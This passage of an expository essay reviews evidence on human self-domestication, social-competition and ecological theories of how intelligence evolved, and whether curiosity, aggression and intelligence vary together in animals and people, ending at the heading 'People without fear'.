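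In 2020 Kathryn Lord and colleagues pointed out that Belyaev's foxes descended from fur-farm foxes in Canada, not directly from wild ones. People had bred foxes on those farms since the late nineteenth century, and some already had white patches. Some of the traits credited to Belyaev's selection may therefore have existed before he started and become more common by chance or through inbreeding.

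Defenders of the experiment reply that some of the traits became more common in the tame foxes than in farmed foxes not selected for tameness. That is the right comparison and answers part of the objection, but it doesn't make the foxes a good model of what happens when a wild species first becomes tame. The history of the farms doesn't undermine the behavioural result, since the selected foxes did become much friendlier.

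A second criticism is that the domestication syndrome is poorly defined. Different authors list different traits, and few domesticated species have them all, so the syndrome is too easy to find. Wrangham concedes that the unpredictable mix of traits "undermines confidence" in using it to infer selection against aggression. He replies that the traits occur together with statistical regularity, and that tameness is the only one known in every domesticated mammal and bird. He therefore defines domestication purely as a reduction in reactive aggression. This makes the concept clearer but doesn't help interpret a fossil skull, which can show some of the optional traits but not a reduction in reactive aggression.

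Kimbrough, Myers and Robson (2021), in *Infanticide and Human Self Domestication*, relay a further objection from Marcelo Sánchez-Villagra and Carel van Schaik. Belyaev's team chose which foxes could breed and selected for one trait as strongly as they could. Nobody bred early humans this way, and a slow, unintended process might have had different effects. Wrangham's account requires something in human society that acted against aggressive males for thousands of generations.

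### Who stopped the violent men?

In most primates that live in groups with several males and several females, the top male gets his position by beating the other males in fights, and he usually fathers the most offspring. If our ancestors lived like this, selection favoured the best fighters. Wrangham reviews nine proposals for what changed and judges each by whether it explains how the best fighters lost their advantage and why this happened only in *Homo sapiens*.

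Several of the proposals fail because a bully could take what he wanted. One is that females preferred gentler males. Researchers found support for this in the relatively short height of men in societies where women have high status, as we might expect if women with more freedom to choose didn't favour big fighters. But among chimpanzees and some baboons, aggressive males force females to mate with them, and Wrangham thinks early human females would have had the same problem. The psychologist Michael Tomasello proposes that people began to depend on teamwork for food about 400,000 years ago, and nobody wanted a violent partner. But a strong enough male could have let the others hunt and seized the meat, as male lions take food from females.

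The self-control explanation has a similar problem. Bigger-brained primates are better at suppressing an immediate response, so growing brains might have made our ancestors calmer. But a top male with excellent self-control would still gain by attacking anyone who threatened his position.

Other proposals don't fit the dates or the species. Shared child care may have begun nearly two million years ago, which would have affected other human species too. Higher population density might have favoured tolerance, but genetic evidence suggests that the human population fell between 200,000 and 50,000 years ago. Selection between groups could have favoured those with less infighting, but Wrangham doubts it had much effect because human groups exchange members so freely. A cultural version, in which groups with cooperative customs spread, would require sophisticated customs very early. In both versions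 it is also unclear why peaceful groups would win, since societies with more war tend to have more violence between individuals.

Weapons are a more plausible explanation, because they let weaker men kill a stronger one. But people were making good spears by 400,000 years ago, and Neanderthals had dangerous weapons too.

Wrangham favors language as the explanation. Once men could talk well enough to plot, several weaker men could agree to kill a bully, choose a moment when he couldn't fight back, and do it at little risk to themselves. Chimpanzees also kill members of their own groups, but they can't tell each other whom they want to kill or agree on a time to attack. Anthropologists have recorded executions among mobile hunter-gatherers on every inhabited continent, and aggressive bullies were common victims. The anthropologist Christopher Boehm had already argued that such executions shaped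 human morality.

This theory explains why reactive aggression could fall while proactive aggression stayed high. Men calmly planned and carried out the killing of those who flew into a rage at every challenge.

Nobody knows how many executions there were, which Wrangham admits makes the theory hard to test. Data from living foragers give it little support. Kimbrough and colleagues cite a study of the Ache of Paraguay in which only one of the 87 males who died between the ages of 15 and 54 was killed by a member of his own band. Wrangham could answer that the threat of execution now keeps most men in line, or that the worst tempers disappeared long ago.

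The killings may not have needed to be common. Suppose a genetic variant makes men more aggressive, and its carriers leave 0.1% fewer offspring even after counting its advantages. The ratio of carriers to non-carriers then shrinks by 0.1% each generation. For the variant to fall from 90% of the population to 10%, the ratio has to fall from 9 to 1/9, which takes about 4,400 generations. Wrangham counts at least 12,000 since self-domestication began. Many genes affect aggression, so the real process would be messier, but by this estimate a weak pressure had time to work. The other proposals are therefore also harder to dismiss as too weak, since they fail only if bullies still left more offspring overall.

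Another problem, according to Kimbrough and colleagues, is that a violent man could have had violent brothers, and a small gang who protected each other might have suppressed everyone else. They suggest that elders reduced aggression more safely by killing the infants of violent men, which would have taken very little language and might have passed for a natural death. Infanticide was common in many foraging societies, and a survey of more than 100 societies lists "the child of a hated father" among the reasons for it. But elders also killed infants because they were weak, orphaned or female, and there is no evidence that they targeted the children of violent men often enough to reduce aggression. The researchers call their evidence largely circumstantial and propose checking whether genes linked with reactive aggression are more common in the skeletons of Stone Age infants than in those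 of adults.

The date of language is also a problem for Wrangham. In *From Physical Aggression to Verbal Behavior*, Progovac and Benítez-Burraco (2019) propose that until about 50,000 years ago people had only simple grammar, enough for two-word insults like "cry-baby" and "kill-joy" but too crude for planning. In their view, insults gradually replaced blows, calmer people talked more, and language and self-domestication strengthened each other. They place large-scale planned violence later, after complex language developed. If they are right, the plots can't have started self-domestication. However, their dates are as speculative as Wrangham's, since they infer early grammar mainly from modern languages.

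Wrangham has shown that a theory of this kind must explain what stopped the bully, and a coalition is the most convincing answer so far. The claims that the coalition needed sophisticated language and that it formed 300,000 years ago are much less certain.

### Whether tolerance made people cleverer

Hare attributes the growth of human intelligence partly to reduced aggression. An ape that can't sit near another without fighting has few chances to watch it, copy it or work with it. If our ancestors became more tolerant, they could have learned more from each other, even before their brains changed. Progovac and Benítez-Burraco similarly suggest that less aggression improved teaching and learning, which helped language become more complex.

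The foxes provide some support. In 2005 Hare and colleagues hid food and pointed to it, and fox kits from the tame line used the gesture better than kits from an unselected line, though nobody had bred them for this skill. But a fox that isn't afraid of people can pay more attention to what they do, so the tame kits may have done better because they were calmer, not because they were better at thinking. Following a pointing finger is also a narrow skill. The result is good evidence that fear and hostility can prevent an animal from using abilities it already has, but weaker evidence that removing fear and hostility creates new abilities.

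Tolerance is unlikely to explain why human brains became large. By one estimate, they were notably large 500,000 to 600,000 years ago, well before the first signs of self-domestication. Domesticated animals also usually have smaller brains than their wild relatives, and bonobos have smaller brains than chimpanzees. If self-domestication helped human intelligence, it probably did so by changing what people learned from each other. Around 300,000 years ago, people began using ochre, made more complex stone tools and carried stone much further than before. The timing roughly fits Hare's theory, but it would also fit a theory in which greater intelligence made people more tolerant.

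Intelligence can affect the two kinds of aggression in opposite ways. *Honor in the Wild*, following Wrangham, attributes both the fall in reactive aggression and a greater capacity for proactive aggression to self-control. Someone who can hold back a punch can also wait for a better time to attack. Planning also makes an attack safer for the attacker. In the hawk–dove game, reducing the expected harm from fighting makes more prizes worth fighting for.

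Humans are therefore good evidence that high intelligence doesn't need a quick temper, whether or not self-domestication is the reason we have less of one. Our record of planned killing doesn't show that intelligence needs proactive aggression, because being able to plan an attack is different from wanting to carry it out. Bonobos solve problems and compete for mates without any confirmed killings. Among humans, the homicide rate in the least violent parts of the world is as low as 0.01%, and people there can plan as well as anyone else.

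## Whether competition made animals intelligent

If weaker men did join together to kill bullies, they had to work out whom they could trust and what the bully would do next. Many biologists think our ancestors became intelligent mainly because they had to solve problems like these, which other people created. This is a claim about how intelligence evolved, so it could be true even if a mind can now be intelligent without rivals.

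### Why rivalry could run away

The zoologist Richard Alexander set out the best-known version of the theory in 1989 and 1990, and Flinn, Geary and Ward (2005) developed it in *Ecological dominance, social competition, and coalitionary arms races*. They argue that selection in most species comes largely from hunger, predators, disease and weather. As our ancestors got better at coping with these, probably with the help of tools and thrown weapons, other people became the main obstacle to leaving offspring. Alexander wrote that humans became "their own principal hostile force of nature", and he called such a species ecologically dominant.

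Selection keeps favouring more social skill because each gain raises the skill that rivals need. Suppose a man who can guess his rival's next move usually wins the contest for allies. If he leaves more children and they inherit this ability, it will eventually be common, and guessing one move ahead will no longer help anyone win. The advantage will then go to whoever can guess what his rival expects him to do. Cracking nuts doesn't create the same pressure, because nuts don't get harder as people get better at cracking them. Once most people can crack them, extra skill gains them little.

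Intelligence should therefore keep growing until something stops it, even if the climate and the food supply stay the same. Predators often stop races of this kind. Male guppies with bigger, brighter tails attract more females but also attract predators. Flinn and colleagues think ecological dominance removed most such checks on our ancestors. They report that the brains of hominins (humans and our extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) grew by more than 250% in less than three million years, with much of the growth in the last 500,000 years.

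Chimpanzees have rivals too, so the theory has to explain why only humans became so intelligent. Alexander's answer is ecological dominance, but our ancestors could hardly have achieved it with tools and weapons unless they were already fairly clever. The theory is therefore better at explaining how intelligence grew than how it began. Flinn and colleagues also go too far when they say that the arms race has no inherent limit. A human brain is about 2% of the body's weight but uses about 20% of its energy at rest, so the need for food would limit brain growth even if all the problems people faced were social.

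### A model of competing males

*The dynamics of Machiavellian intelligence* (Gavrilets and Vose, 2006) tested whether such a race could happen in a simulated population. "Machiavellian" refers to strategies such as deception, manipulation and forming alliances. Males in groups of 50 to 150 individuals competed for mates, using strategies they invented or learned from others. Genes controlled how easily a male learned strategies and how many his brain could hold. Both abilities lowered a child's chance of surviving, to represent the drawbacks of a large brain.

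Each strategy had a value between 0 and 1, and a male's score, m, was the total value of the strategies he knew. The probability that male i beat male j was

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5(mᵢ − mⱼ)))

A male's chance of winning depends only on the difference between his score and his rival's. With about four extra strategies of average value, he is two points ahead and wins 73% of the time. If his rivals learn the same four, his chance drops back to 50%, and a male who never learned them wins only 27% of his contests against those who did.

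For thousands of generations, the ability to learn and the capacity to store what was learned barely evolved, because each was useless without the other and both had drawbacks. Eventually, some individuals had a little of each by chance, and both then grew rapidly. With realistic settings, this growth usually began after 5,000 to 25,000 generations, and substantial abilities evolved within another 5,000 to 10,000. Learning ability levelled off when its drawbacks balanced its benefits, but storage capacity rose to about the maximum the researchers allowed.

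The settings made this growth likely once it had started. The largest brain in the model reduced a child's chance of survival by only 22%. If an unbeaten male could have ten mates and an average male had one, a male who won 73% of contests would have about 3.5. We also can't learn much about real apes from the waiting time, because the simulated animals began with no ability to learn from each other. Gavrilets and Vose say they wanted to find out whether the argument was plausible, not to prove that it explains human history.

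### A model of cooperating partners

Working with a partner also takes judgement, because the partner may accept help and give nothing back. McNally, Brown and Jackson (2012), in *Cooperation and the evolution of intelligence*, simulated groups of 50 players controlled by artificial neural networks, which are sets of linked units loosely modelled on nerve cells that combine numbers. A player could have up to ten units for computation and ten for memory, but having more reduced its fitness. A player with none either always cooperated or always cheated.

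Each player met every other player for repeated rounds of one of two games. The table shows what a player earned in a round.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Snowdrift game |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 6 | 5 |
| It cheats and its partner cooperates | 7 | 8 |
| It cooperates and its partner cheats | 1 | 2 |
| Both cheat | 2 | 1 |

In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player earns more by cheating, whatever its partner does. Over many rounds, cheating can earn a player less if its partner remembers earlier moves. Suppose two players cooperate at first and then copy each other's last move, a strategy called tit-for-tat. Over ten rounds, each earns 60. A player that always cheats against tit-for-tat earns 7 once and 2 nine times, for a total of 25. In the snowdrift game, both players share the benefit of any cooperation, as when two animals hunt together, so a player does better to cooperate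 even if its partner cheats.

The researchers ran each game ten times for 50,000 generations. Strategies like tit-for-tat evolved, often with a longer memory, so a player might tolerate one cheat and retaliate after two. Other players cooperated at first and then began to cheat. Selection for extra units was strongest when cooperation was rising above the level that single meetings would support. As strategies became more complex, selection favoured brains that could outwit them, much as in Alexander's theory.

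Once cooperation was common enough, players that always cooperated could do well without a memory and avoid its fitness penalty. They spread, and then cheats spread by exploiting them. So cooperation selected for intelligence here only because cheating was still possible. McNally and colleagues suggest that close kinship may hinder the evolution of intelligence, because relatives can evolve to help each other unconditionally. Intelligence also did not make the players more cooperative on average. More intelligent populations cooperated somewhat less in the prisoner's dilemma, and the difference was tiny in the snowdrift game.

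Neither simulation can show whether social problems mattered more than finding food, since the simulated animals had no other use for their brains.

### Food, tools and changing habitats

According to ecological theories, animals became intelligent by solving problems that would exist even without rivals. A monkey that eats fruit may need to remember which trees have ripe fruit, and an ape that eats nuts has to open them. Darwin thought tools and intelligence reinforced each other, since cleverer apes made better tools and benefited more from them. Other theorists argue that unstable climates favoured animals that could cope with unfamiliar conditions.

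Crespi, Flinn and Summers (2022), who defend Alexander's theory in *Runaway Social Selection in Human Evolution*, object that tools appeared at least a million years before hominin brains grew much. This is a good objection to the idea that the first tools quickly led to bigger brains. It is a weaker objection to the idea that later tools led to bigger brains because they were harder to make.

Flinn and colleagues also point out that many species hunt, live on savannas and survived the same changes in climate without developing minds like ours. Sterelny (2007), in *Social intelligence, human intelligence and niche construction*, agrees that outside changes can't explain what was unique to our lineage. He proposes that hominins adapted to conditions that earlier hominins had created. If parents learned to dig up deep roots, for example, their children would grow up in a group where skill at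 digging mattered. This kind of feedback could also speed up brain growth without anyone having to outwit a rival.

*Runaway brain‐culture coevolution as a reason for larger brains* extends the point to any skill that is hard to learn, passes from one individual to another and helps its owner reproduce. It treats Gavrilets and Vose's model as one example. The males in that model could just as well have been competing to make the best spears. Rapid brain growth is therefore not evidence for social scheming in particular.

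### Diet and group size in primates

One way to compare the theories is to see which primates have the largest brains. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar found that species living in larger groups tended to have a larger neocortex, the outer part of the brain, relative to the rest of the brain. According to *Investigating the evolutionary drivers of primate brain size*, the percentage of fruit in their diet made no difference.

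DeCasien, Williams and Higham (2017) challenged this in *Primate brain size is predicted by diet but not sociality*. They studied more than 140 species, over three times as many as previous studies, according to the World Economic Forum's *Forget social lives, our brain size could all be down to diet* (2017). They allowed for body size and for shared ancestry, since close relatives may have inherited similar brains. With both accounted for, diet predicted brain size, but group size, social system and mating system did not. Fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters.

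Fruit may favour intelligence because it is scattered and ripens at different times. But it is also richer in energy than leaves, so perhaps it lets fruit-eaters fuel bigger brains. Either explanation would produce much the same correlation between eating fruit and brain size. If energy is the explanation, something else must have made a bigger brain useful.

Later studies have found a larger role for social life. Grabowski, Kopperud and colleagues (2022) concluded that both diet and sociality affect the evolution of primate brain size. All the best statistical models for primates in *Why big brains?* included some measure of diet, but the study also linked brain volume to two measures of sociality.

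Researchers disagree partly because they measure different things. Shultz and Dunbar (2022), in *Socioecological complexity in primate groups and its cognitive correlates*, combined 44 published analyses. Sociality was consistently associated with absolute brain size and neocortex size, while diet was associated with brain size relative to body size. Nobody knows for certain which of these best measures intelligence. The analysis also suggests that a larger neocortex leads to larger groups. If so, group size may be partly a result of intelligence.

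Group size is a poor measure of competition. A dozen baboons that form alliances and steal from each other may have to outwit rivals more often than a hundred antelope that mostly graze. So even if every study had found that sociality predicts brain size, competition might not be the reason.

### A model of what a brain costs

In *Inference of ecological and social drivers of human brain-size evolution*, González-Forero and Gardner (2018) compared the theories using a single mathematical model. Each simulated female divides her energy between growing her brain, her reproductive tissue and the rest of her body. A larger brain lets her acquire more skill, which she uses to get more energy. The researchers looked for the pattern of growth that no rare alternative could displace, and compared the resulting brain and body with those of real women.

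A female faces four kinds of challenge: working alone against nature, working with a partner against nature, competing alone against another female, and competing with a partner against another pair. Her chance of success is c/(c + d), where c is her competence and d is the difficulty. Against nature, d is fixed. If d is 10, raising her competence from 10 to 30 raises her chance of success from 50% to 75%. Against another female, d is the rival's competence, so if two equally competent females improve by the same amount, each still succeeds half the time.

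The best match to modern humans came from this mixture of challenges:

| Challenge | Share |
|---|---|
| Alone against nature | 60% |
| With a partner against nature | 30% |
| Pair against pair | 10% |
| Alone against another female | about 0% |

With this mixture, the model gave an adult brain of 1.28 kilograms, close to the observed 1.31.

These figures are shares of the challenges a female faces, so they don't mean that cooperation caused 30% of the growth in the brain. In this model, cooperation makes brains smaller, because a female can rely on her partner's skill and spend less energy on her own. Competition between individuals sometimes made brains larger, but it also made bodies too small, because clever rivals left everyone short of energy. When competition was more frequent, growing a brain could stop being worthwhile, and females reproduced early instead.

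So an arms race can end in collapse, which Alexander's argument doesn't lead us to expect. Gavrilets and Vose found a runaway partly because the males in their model competed for mates, and losing didn't reduce the food anyone had for growing a brain. González-Forero and Gardner left out competition for mates, so their model counts against the idea that women became clever by competing for food but has little bearing on the idea that people became clever by competing for mates.

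The exact percentages also depend on the assumptions. The researchers tried shares only in steps of 10 percentage points. They could vary the 60% and 30% somewhat and still get a good match, but small changes in the competitive shares made it much worse. More seriously, they chose values for nine less certain quantities, including the energy memory requires, from within reasonable ranges because those values gave a good match when all the challenges were ecological, which favored the ecological explanation. With the same values, the match was more than ten times worse for three small-brained hominins, including *Homo naledi*, than for the others.

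In the model, brains and bodies like ours evolved only if each new skill kept bringing a young female substantially more energy. González-Forero and Gardner suggest that culture could have made this possible, because a child who can learn from a whole group doesn't soon run out of useful things to learn. The model doesn't include culture, so it doesn't rule out a social explanation based on learning from others.

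A later model raises doubts about whether selection favoured large brains directly. In *Evolutionary–developmental (evo-devo) dynamics of hominin brain size*, González-Forero (2024) again got human-sized brains when life was ecologically challenging and, apparently, culture accumulated. This time brains evolved to be larger because brain size was genetically correlated with the size of egg-producing tissue, which selection did favour. If so, it may be a mistake to ask which problem the large brain evolved to solve.

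### Octopuses

Octopuses are hard to reconcile with the view that intelligence comes from social competition. In laboratories, they have learned to tell shapes apart, find their way through mazes and open jars to get food. Yet most species live alone and meet mainly to mate or fight. A mother usually dies around the time her eggs hatch, so her young can't learn from her. Many species live for only a year or two, which leaves little time to form alliances.

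Biologists have suggested that octopuses became clever after their ancestors lost their shells. Without a shell, a soft animal has to hide from predators or trick them, but it can reach into crevices for crabs and shellfish. Predators and prey can improve in response to each other, so octopuses may have been in an arms race, though mostly with other species.

Octopuses do have rivals, as a defender of social competition could point out. Males fight over females, octopuses sometimes eat each other, and a few populations live crowded together. But beating a stranger in an occasional fight doesn't require an animal to keep track of who is allied with whom, the skill at the centre of Alexander's theory.

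Bears and members of the weasel family are another problem for social theories. *Multiple Determinants of Whole and Regional Brain Volume among Terrestrial Carnivorans* notes that both groups are largely solitary but have relatively large brains. It found no sign that social life explains overall brain size in carnivores, although more social species had a relatively larger cerebrum, the part of the brain most involved in complex behaviour.

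Octopuses are good evidence that an able learner can evolve without much social competition. They don't refute Alexander's explanation of human intelligence, because social competition might still be necessary to get from an octopus's abilities to ours.

### Outwitting a rival without fighting

Even if competition made our ancestors intelligent, it need not have been aggressive. Alexander himself emphasised success through cooperation. Animals can also compete through deception, as when a monkey hides food from a stronger one instead of fighting over it. Dunbar and Shultz (2017) report in *Why are there so many explanations for primate brain evolution?* that primate species with a relatively larger neocortex deceive each other more often.

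Dunbar and Shultz object that exploitation can't be the whole explanation, since animals would have no reason to form close groups if their companions brought them only trouble. People also compete to be chosen as partners. Crespi and colleagues argue that those who seem honest, reliable and generous attract better allies, which favours both generous people and those who can tell when generosity is fake. For a similar reason, the primatologist Frans de Waal was uneasy about calling his chimpanzees Machiavellian. The Montreal Review's *Machiavellian intelligence in primates and Machiavelli* quotes his example of a male waiting for the right moment to make peace with his rival.

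Aggression may even weaken selection for intelligence. If the strongest male can take what he wants, the others gain less by being clever. Crespi and colleagues expect contests of wits to matter most between males who are physically well matched, because strength can't settle the outcome.

But alliances often get their power from the threat of force. Flinn and colleagues think groups of male relatives fought other such groups, and a man who could plan or foresee a raid might well have left more children. None of the three models can show how much this mattered, because their simulated animals cannot injure rivals. A model in which animals could either attack or outwit a rival would test more directly whether aggression helped intelligence evolve or held it back.

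## Whether curiosity, aggression and intelligence vary together

If intelligence depended on curiosity or aggression, we might expect the most intelligent members of a species to be the most curious or the most aggressive. Curiosity and aggression might also be linked to each other, so that evolution could hardly reduce one without reducing the other. Biologists look for such links by giving the same animals several tests and checking whether the animals that score high on one also score high on another.

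### Whether aggressive animals explore more

A behavioural syndrome is a correlation between individuals' behaviours in different situations. For example, the fish that attack rivals most readily may also venture closest to predators. All the fish might fight less when a predator is near, but those that usually fight most would still fight more than the rest.

In 1976 the biologist Felicity Huntingford reported a syndrome of this kind in three-spined sticklebacks, small fish whose males defend territories. The more aggressive sticklebacks were also bolder towards predators and more active in unfamiliar surroundings. Twenty years later, Verbeek and colleagues found that great tits which readily explored a new environment tended to be more aggressive.

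Later studies of both species disagreed. Garamszegi, Markó and Herczeg's *A meta-analysis of correlated behaviours with implications for behavioural syndromes* combined 105 correlations between activity, aggression, exploration and risk-taking from more than 50 vertebrate species. A correlation of 1 means that two measures rise together perfectly, 0 means no consistent link, and −1 means that one falls as the other rises. The average was 0.264. Studies that find no link are less likely to be published, and correcting for this lowered the average to 0.198.

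That is a weak link. If both behaviours follow a bell curve, an animal that is above average in one has about a 56% chance of being above average in the other, compared with 50% if they were unrelated. The correlations also varied widely within species, from −0.22 to 0.57 in great tits and from 0.04 to 0.81 in sticklebacks. Some of this variation must be chance, because the average study tested only 45 animals. A study would need about 198 animals to have a good chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.198.

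The link between animals' lasting tendencies may be stronger than these figures suggest, because an animal doesn't behave the same way every day. Garamszegi and colleagues measured this with repeatability, the share of the variation in a behaviour that comes from consistent differences between individuals. It averaged about 0.48 in the studies that reported it. If the day-to-day changes in two behaviours are unrelated, then

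observed correlation = correlation between lasting tendencies × repeatability

An observed correlation of 0.198 would then mean that the lasting tendencies correlate at about 0.41. But the day-to-day changes may well be related, since a hungry animal might both explore and fight more. If so, the true correlation between the lasting tendencies would be below 0.41.

The average also includes pairs of behaviours that have nothing to do with curiosity or aggression. A companion paper, *A meta-analysis of correlated behaviors with implications for behavioral syndromes* (Garamszegi, Markó and Herczeg, 2013), used 81 papers to examine the pairs separately. The link between aggression and exploring a new environment consistently weakened when the researchers accounted for the other behaviours.

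Activity may explain part of this. An animal that moves around a lot will cover more of a strange room, whether or not it is curious, and will probably run into more rivals. In the 2013 analysis, activity correlated at 0.345 with exploring a new environment but only 0.074 with exploring a new object. So tests with new objects are probably a better measure of interest in novelty, although an animal that approaches an object quickly may be fearless rather than curious.

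These tests give little support to the idea that these traits vary together. *Among-year variation in the repeatability, within- and between-individual, and phenotypic correlations* reports eight years of tests on wild collared flycatchers. Birds that were more willing to approach something new were slightly more aggressive on average, with a correlation of 0.18, but the uncertainty range included zero and the correlation was negative in 2011. Aggression was more clearly correlated with risk-taking, at 0.32.

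Zebra finches showed the opposite pattern in young adulthood. In *Personality over ontogeny in zebra finches*, the more aggressive birds at this stage were less willing to approach a novel object, with a correlation of −0.57. Aggression was not significantly linked to any of the other traits before or after this stage.

### How predators and upbringing change the link

Exposure to predators can create a behavioral syndrome, in which traits such as boldness and aggression vary together. Smith and Blumstein (2012) describe an experiment by Alison Bell and Andrew Sih in which sticklebacks showed no link between these two traits until the researchers exposed them to predators.

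This could happen in two ways. First, predators may catch fish with certain combinations of traits more often. Suppose a pond has equal numbers of bold and aggressive, timid and peaceful, bold and peaceful, and timid and aggressive fish, so that boldness and aggression are uncorrelated. If a pike eats half of the bold, peaceful fish and half of the timid, aggressive ones, but none of the others, the correlation among the survivors will be about 0.33, even though no fish has changed its behaviour and nothing inside the fish ties the two traits together. Second, meeting a predator may change how the survivors behave.

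Traits can also stay correlated while individuals change. Smith and Blumstein describe another study of sticklebacks, from a population that had evolved under heavy predation. The fishes' boldness and aggression fluctuated as they grew up, but the two changed together.

There is less evidence about upbringing. Claudio Carere and colleagues studied how early experience affects great tits and did not find the usual link between exploration and aggression. The zebra finches show that a syndrome can appear at one age and disappear at another, but the cause might have been maturity rather than experience.

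Curiosity and aggression may share some causes, but neither seems to depend on the other. In Garamszegi and colleagues' database, 195 of the 250 correlations were positive. If the same genes or hormones always raised both traits, the link between them should be hard to break. But Garamszegi and colleagues point out that although testosterone usually rises with aggression, one study found that it was lower in birds that explored more, so a single hormone could push the two traits in opposite directions.

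### Whether curious animals are better at solving problems

The best evidence that curious animals solve more problems comes from captive orangutans. *Orientation toward humans predicts cognitive performance in orang-utans* tested 103 of them with an apparatus containing honey. An orangutan could remove a stick from the apparatus, push the stick into a straight channel, make a tool, or feed a rope into a curved channel. Half of the animals completed at most one of these four steps, including 11 that completed none. Only ten got the rope in.

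Orangutans that had been quicker to touch unfamiliar food and a new object in separate tests solved more of the steps, as did those that explored the apparatus in more varied ways. The variety of their exploration explained 27% of the differences in performance, while the time they spent exploring explained 9%. The ten that used the rope had explored for no longer than the others but had tried more actions, especially on the relevant parts. Variety on those parts explained 36% of the differences, compared with 3% for variety on the irrelevant parts.

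The researchers think that exploring taught the orangutans about the apparatus. For example, an orangutan that poked a finger into the curved channel might learn how long the channel was. But an orangutan might explore the right parts because it already understands the problem, in which case intelligence would be guiding the exploration. An animal that tries many things is also more likely to find a solution by luck.

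*Curiosity boosts orang-utan problem-solving ability* (Damerius, Graber and colleagues, 2017) partly avoided these difficulties by measuring curiosity and problem-solving in separate tests. The researchers gave 61 orangutans five tests of how they responded to and explored new things. The orangutans then did tasks that required tool use, causal reasoning, resisting an impulse, or switching to a new rule when the old one stopped working. Of the factors the researchers examined, only curiosity predicted how well the orangutans did.

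This is better evidence for a link, but the researchers counted an animal as curious partly because it responded well to novelty. A frightened orangutan may fail a task because it won't go near the equipment. Like the tame fox kits that were better at following a pointing finger, the bolder orangutans may have been freer to use abilities that the others also had. *Ecological, social, and intrinsic factors affecting wild orangutans’ curiosity* supports treating fear and interest as separate. Young wild orangutans looked at a strange apparatus for longer than adults did and were more likely to touch it, but they also showed more signs of agitation.

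Damerius and colleagues found that care by humans and living with other orangutans made orangutans more curious. Wild orangutans are wary of new things until a companion has handled them, yet they still learn what they need to survive. So an orangutan can become competent without much interest in novelty for its own sake, as long as others show it what is worth examining. A young orangutan still has to be curious enough to watch and try things.

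Orangutans may not be typical. In *Linking personality and cognition*, Dougherty and Guillette combined studies that compared animals' personalities with how quickly or accurately they learned. The studies covered 19 species, including mammals, birds, reptiles, fish and insects. Some found that bolder or more exploratory animals learned better and others found the opposite, so the average link did not differ significantly from zero. Animals that explored a new place quickly did not learn faster, and slow explorers were not better at unlearning an old rule, although many biologists had expected both. Animals bold towards predators did learn faster, but those bold towards new objects or foods did not.

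The results don't necessarily conflict with those from orangutans, because Dougherty and Guillette left out problem-solving tasks. Their reason was that nobody is sure which mental abilities these tasks measure. In a typical learning test, an experimenter repeatedly presents a signal and a reward, so even an incurious animal gets the information it needs. Curiosity should matter more when an animal has to find the information for itself. The analysis has little bearing on aggression, because it grouped aggression with sociability.

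### Curiosity, aggression and test scores in people

Of the five broad traits psychologists often use to describe personality, the closest to curiosity is openness/intellect, the tendency to seek out and enjoy artistic and intellectual pursuits. *The Construct Validity of Intellect and Openness as Distinct Aspects of Personality* cites an analysis of more than 162,000 people in which this trait had a correlation of 0.20 with intelligence, so the two share about 4% of their variation. The trait is therefore a poor predictor of how well someone scores on an intelligence test.

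Even this modest link is hard to interpret. Curious people may learn more and so do better on tests, or people who find thinking easy may come to enjoy it. Some questionnaires also include a question about whether people understand things quickly, which is partly a question about intelligence. Someone who loves paintings may score high on openness without being curious in the sense of wanting information.

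Aggression seems to have no consistent link with ability. In *Intelligence-Personality Relations*, Stanek and Ones (2023) pooled 37 samples of 23,318 people and found a correlation of zero between a lack of aggression and a measure of cognitive ability. They estimate that the true correlation lies between −0.14 and 0.13 in 80% of settings, so even where a link exists, it is usually small. More compassionate people tended to have higher ability, with a correlation of 0.26 after correction for measurement error, based on 17 samples of more than 357,000 people.

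Opposite effects could still average to zero. People who plan their attacks might score higher than average, and people who lose their tempers might score lower. A general questionnaire about aggression would not distinguish the two groups.

Intelligence could also require a trait even if the correlation between them is zero. Differences in the oxygen content of the air at sea level don't predict people's test scores, because everyone gets enough oxygen, but nobody could think without it. Similarly, everyone in these samples might have had as much aggression as intelligence needs. A strong positive correlation wouldn't show that a trait is necessary. Tall people are better at basketball on average, but some short people play it well.

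A link between traits in one species may not hold for other kinds of minds. Curious orangutans may solve more problems because they handle more objects and so get more information. A mind that had a good teacher, or could work out what was worth knowing, might get the same information without curiosity.

### People who lose their initiative

Studying people who have lost a trait is a more useful way to find out whether intelligence requires it. Damage to the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain involved in motivation and movement, can leave a person with almost no initiative. The French neurologist Dominique Laplane called this "loss of psychic self-activation", and he and Bruno Dubois also called it "auto-activation deficit".

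These patients may stay quietly in the same place all day. According to *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation*, they rarely speak or move spontaneously, lose interest in activities that once motivated them, and say their minds feel empty. But when someone prompts them, they become more active for a while. Many also have trouble with planning and self-control, but some have no cognitive impairment.

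The patients with no impairment are the most informative. If intelligence is defined as an ability, a woman who can solve problems when a doctor asks her to is still intelligent, even if she does nothing all day. She has apparently lost her curiosity and most of her other spontaneous motives, but she can still reason. This counts against the functional claim that no intelligent mind can work without curiosity.

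Other patients lose both initiative and ability. De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues (2008), in *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome*, describe a patient whose stroke damaged both sides of the thalamus and part of the basal ganglia. The patient lost initiative, had trouble with planning and control, and produced false memories without meaning to deceive. This doesn't show that the loss of initiative caused the other problems, because a stroke can damage several systems at once.

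A more serious objection is that prompting may restore the patients' missing curiosity. If a doctor's question makes a patient briefly interested in the answer, the patient is not reasoning without curiosity. Researchers could test this by prompting patients and then immediately offering them information they can't use, as in experiments with monkeys. If the patients solved problems but showed no wish for the information, the objection would fail.

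The prompt also gives the patient a goal, even if it doesn't make her curious. So these patients are evidence that intelligence can work without curiosity, but not that it can work without any motive. They also don't show us much about how an incurious but energetic person would behave, because they have lost far more than curiosity.

Some patients have the opposite combination of wanting to do things but not starting them. *Neurobehavioral Initiation and Motivation Problems After Acquired Brain Injury* explains that people with adynamia, a lack of drive after a brain injury, often talk about their plans and goals but can't get themselves to begin. A doctor who saw only that such a patient never explored might wrongly conclude he wasn't curious.

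*Exploration Deficits Under Ecological Conditions as a Marker of Apathy* reports that people with frontotemporal dementia explored a room less on their own initiative, even though researchers had stocked it with each person's favourite food, drinks, magazines and music. Dementia also damages thinking, so we can't tell from these patients whether intelligence survives the loss of exploration.

### People without fear

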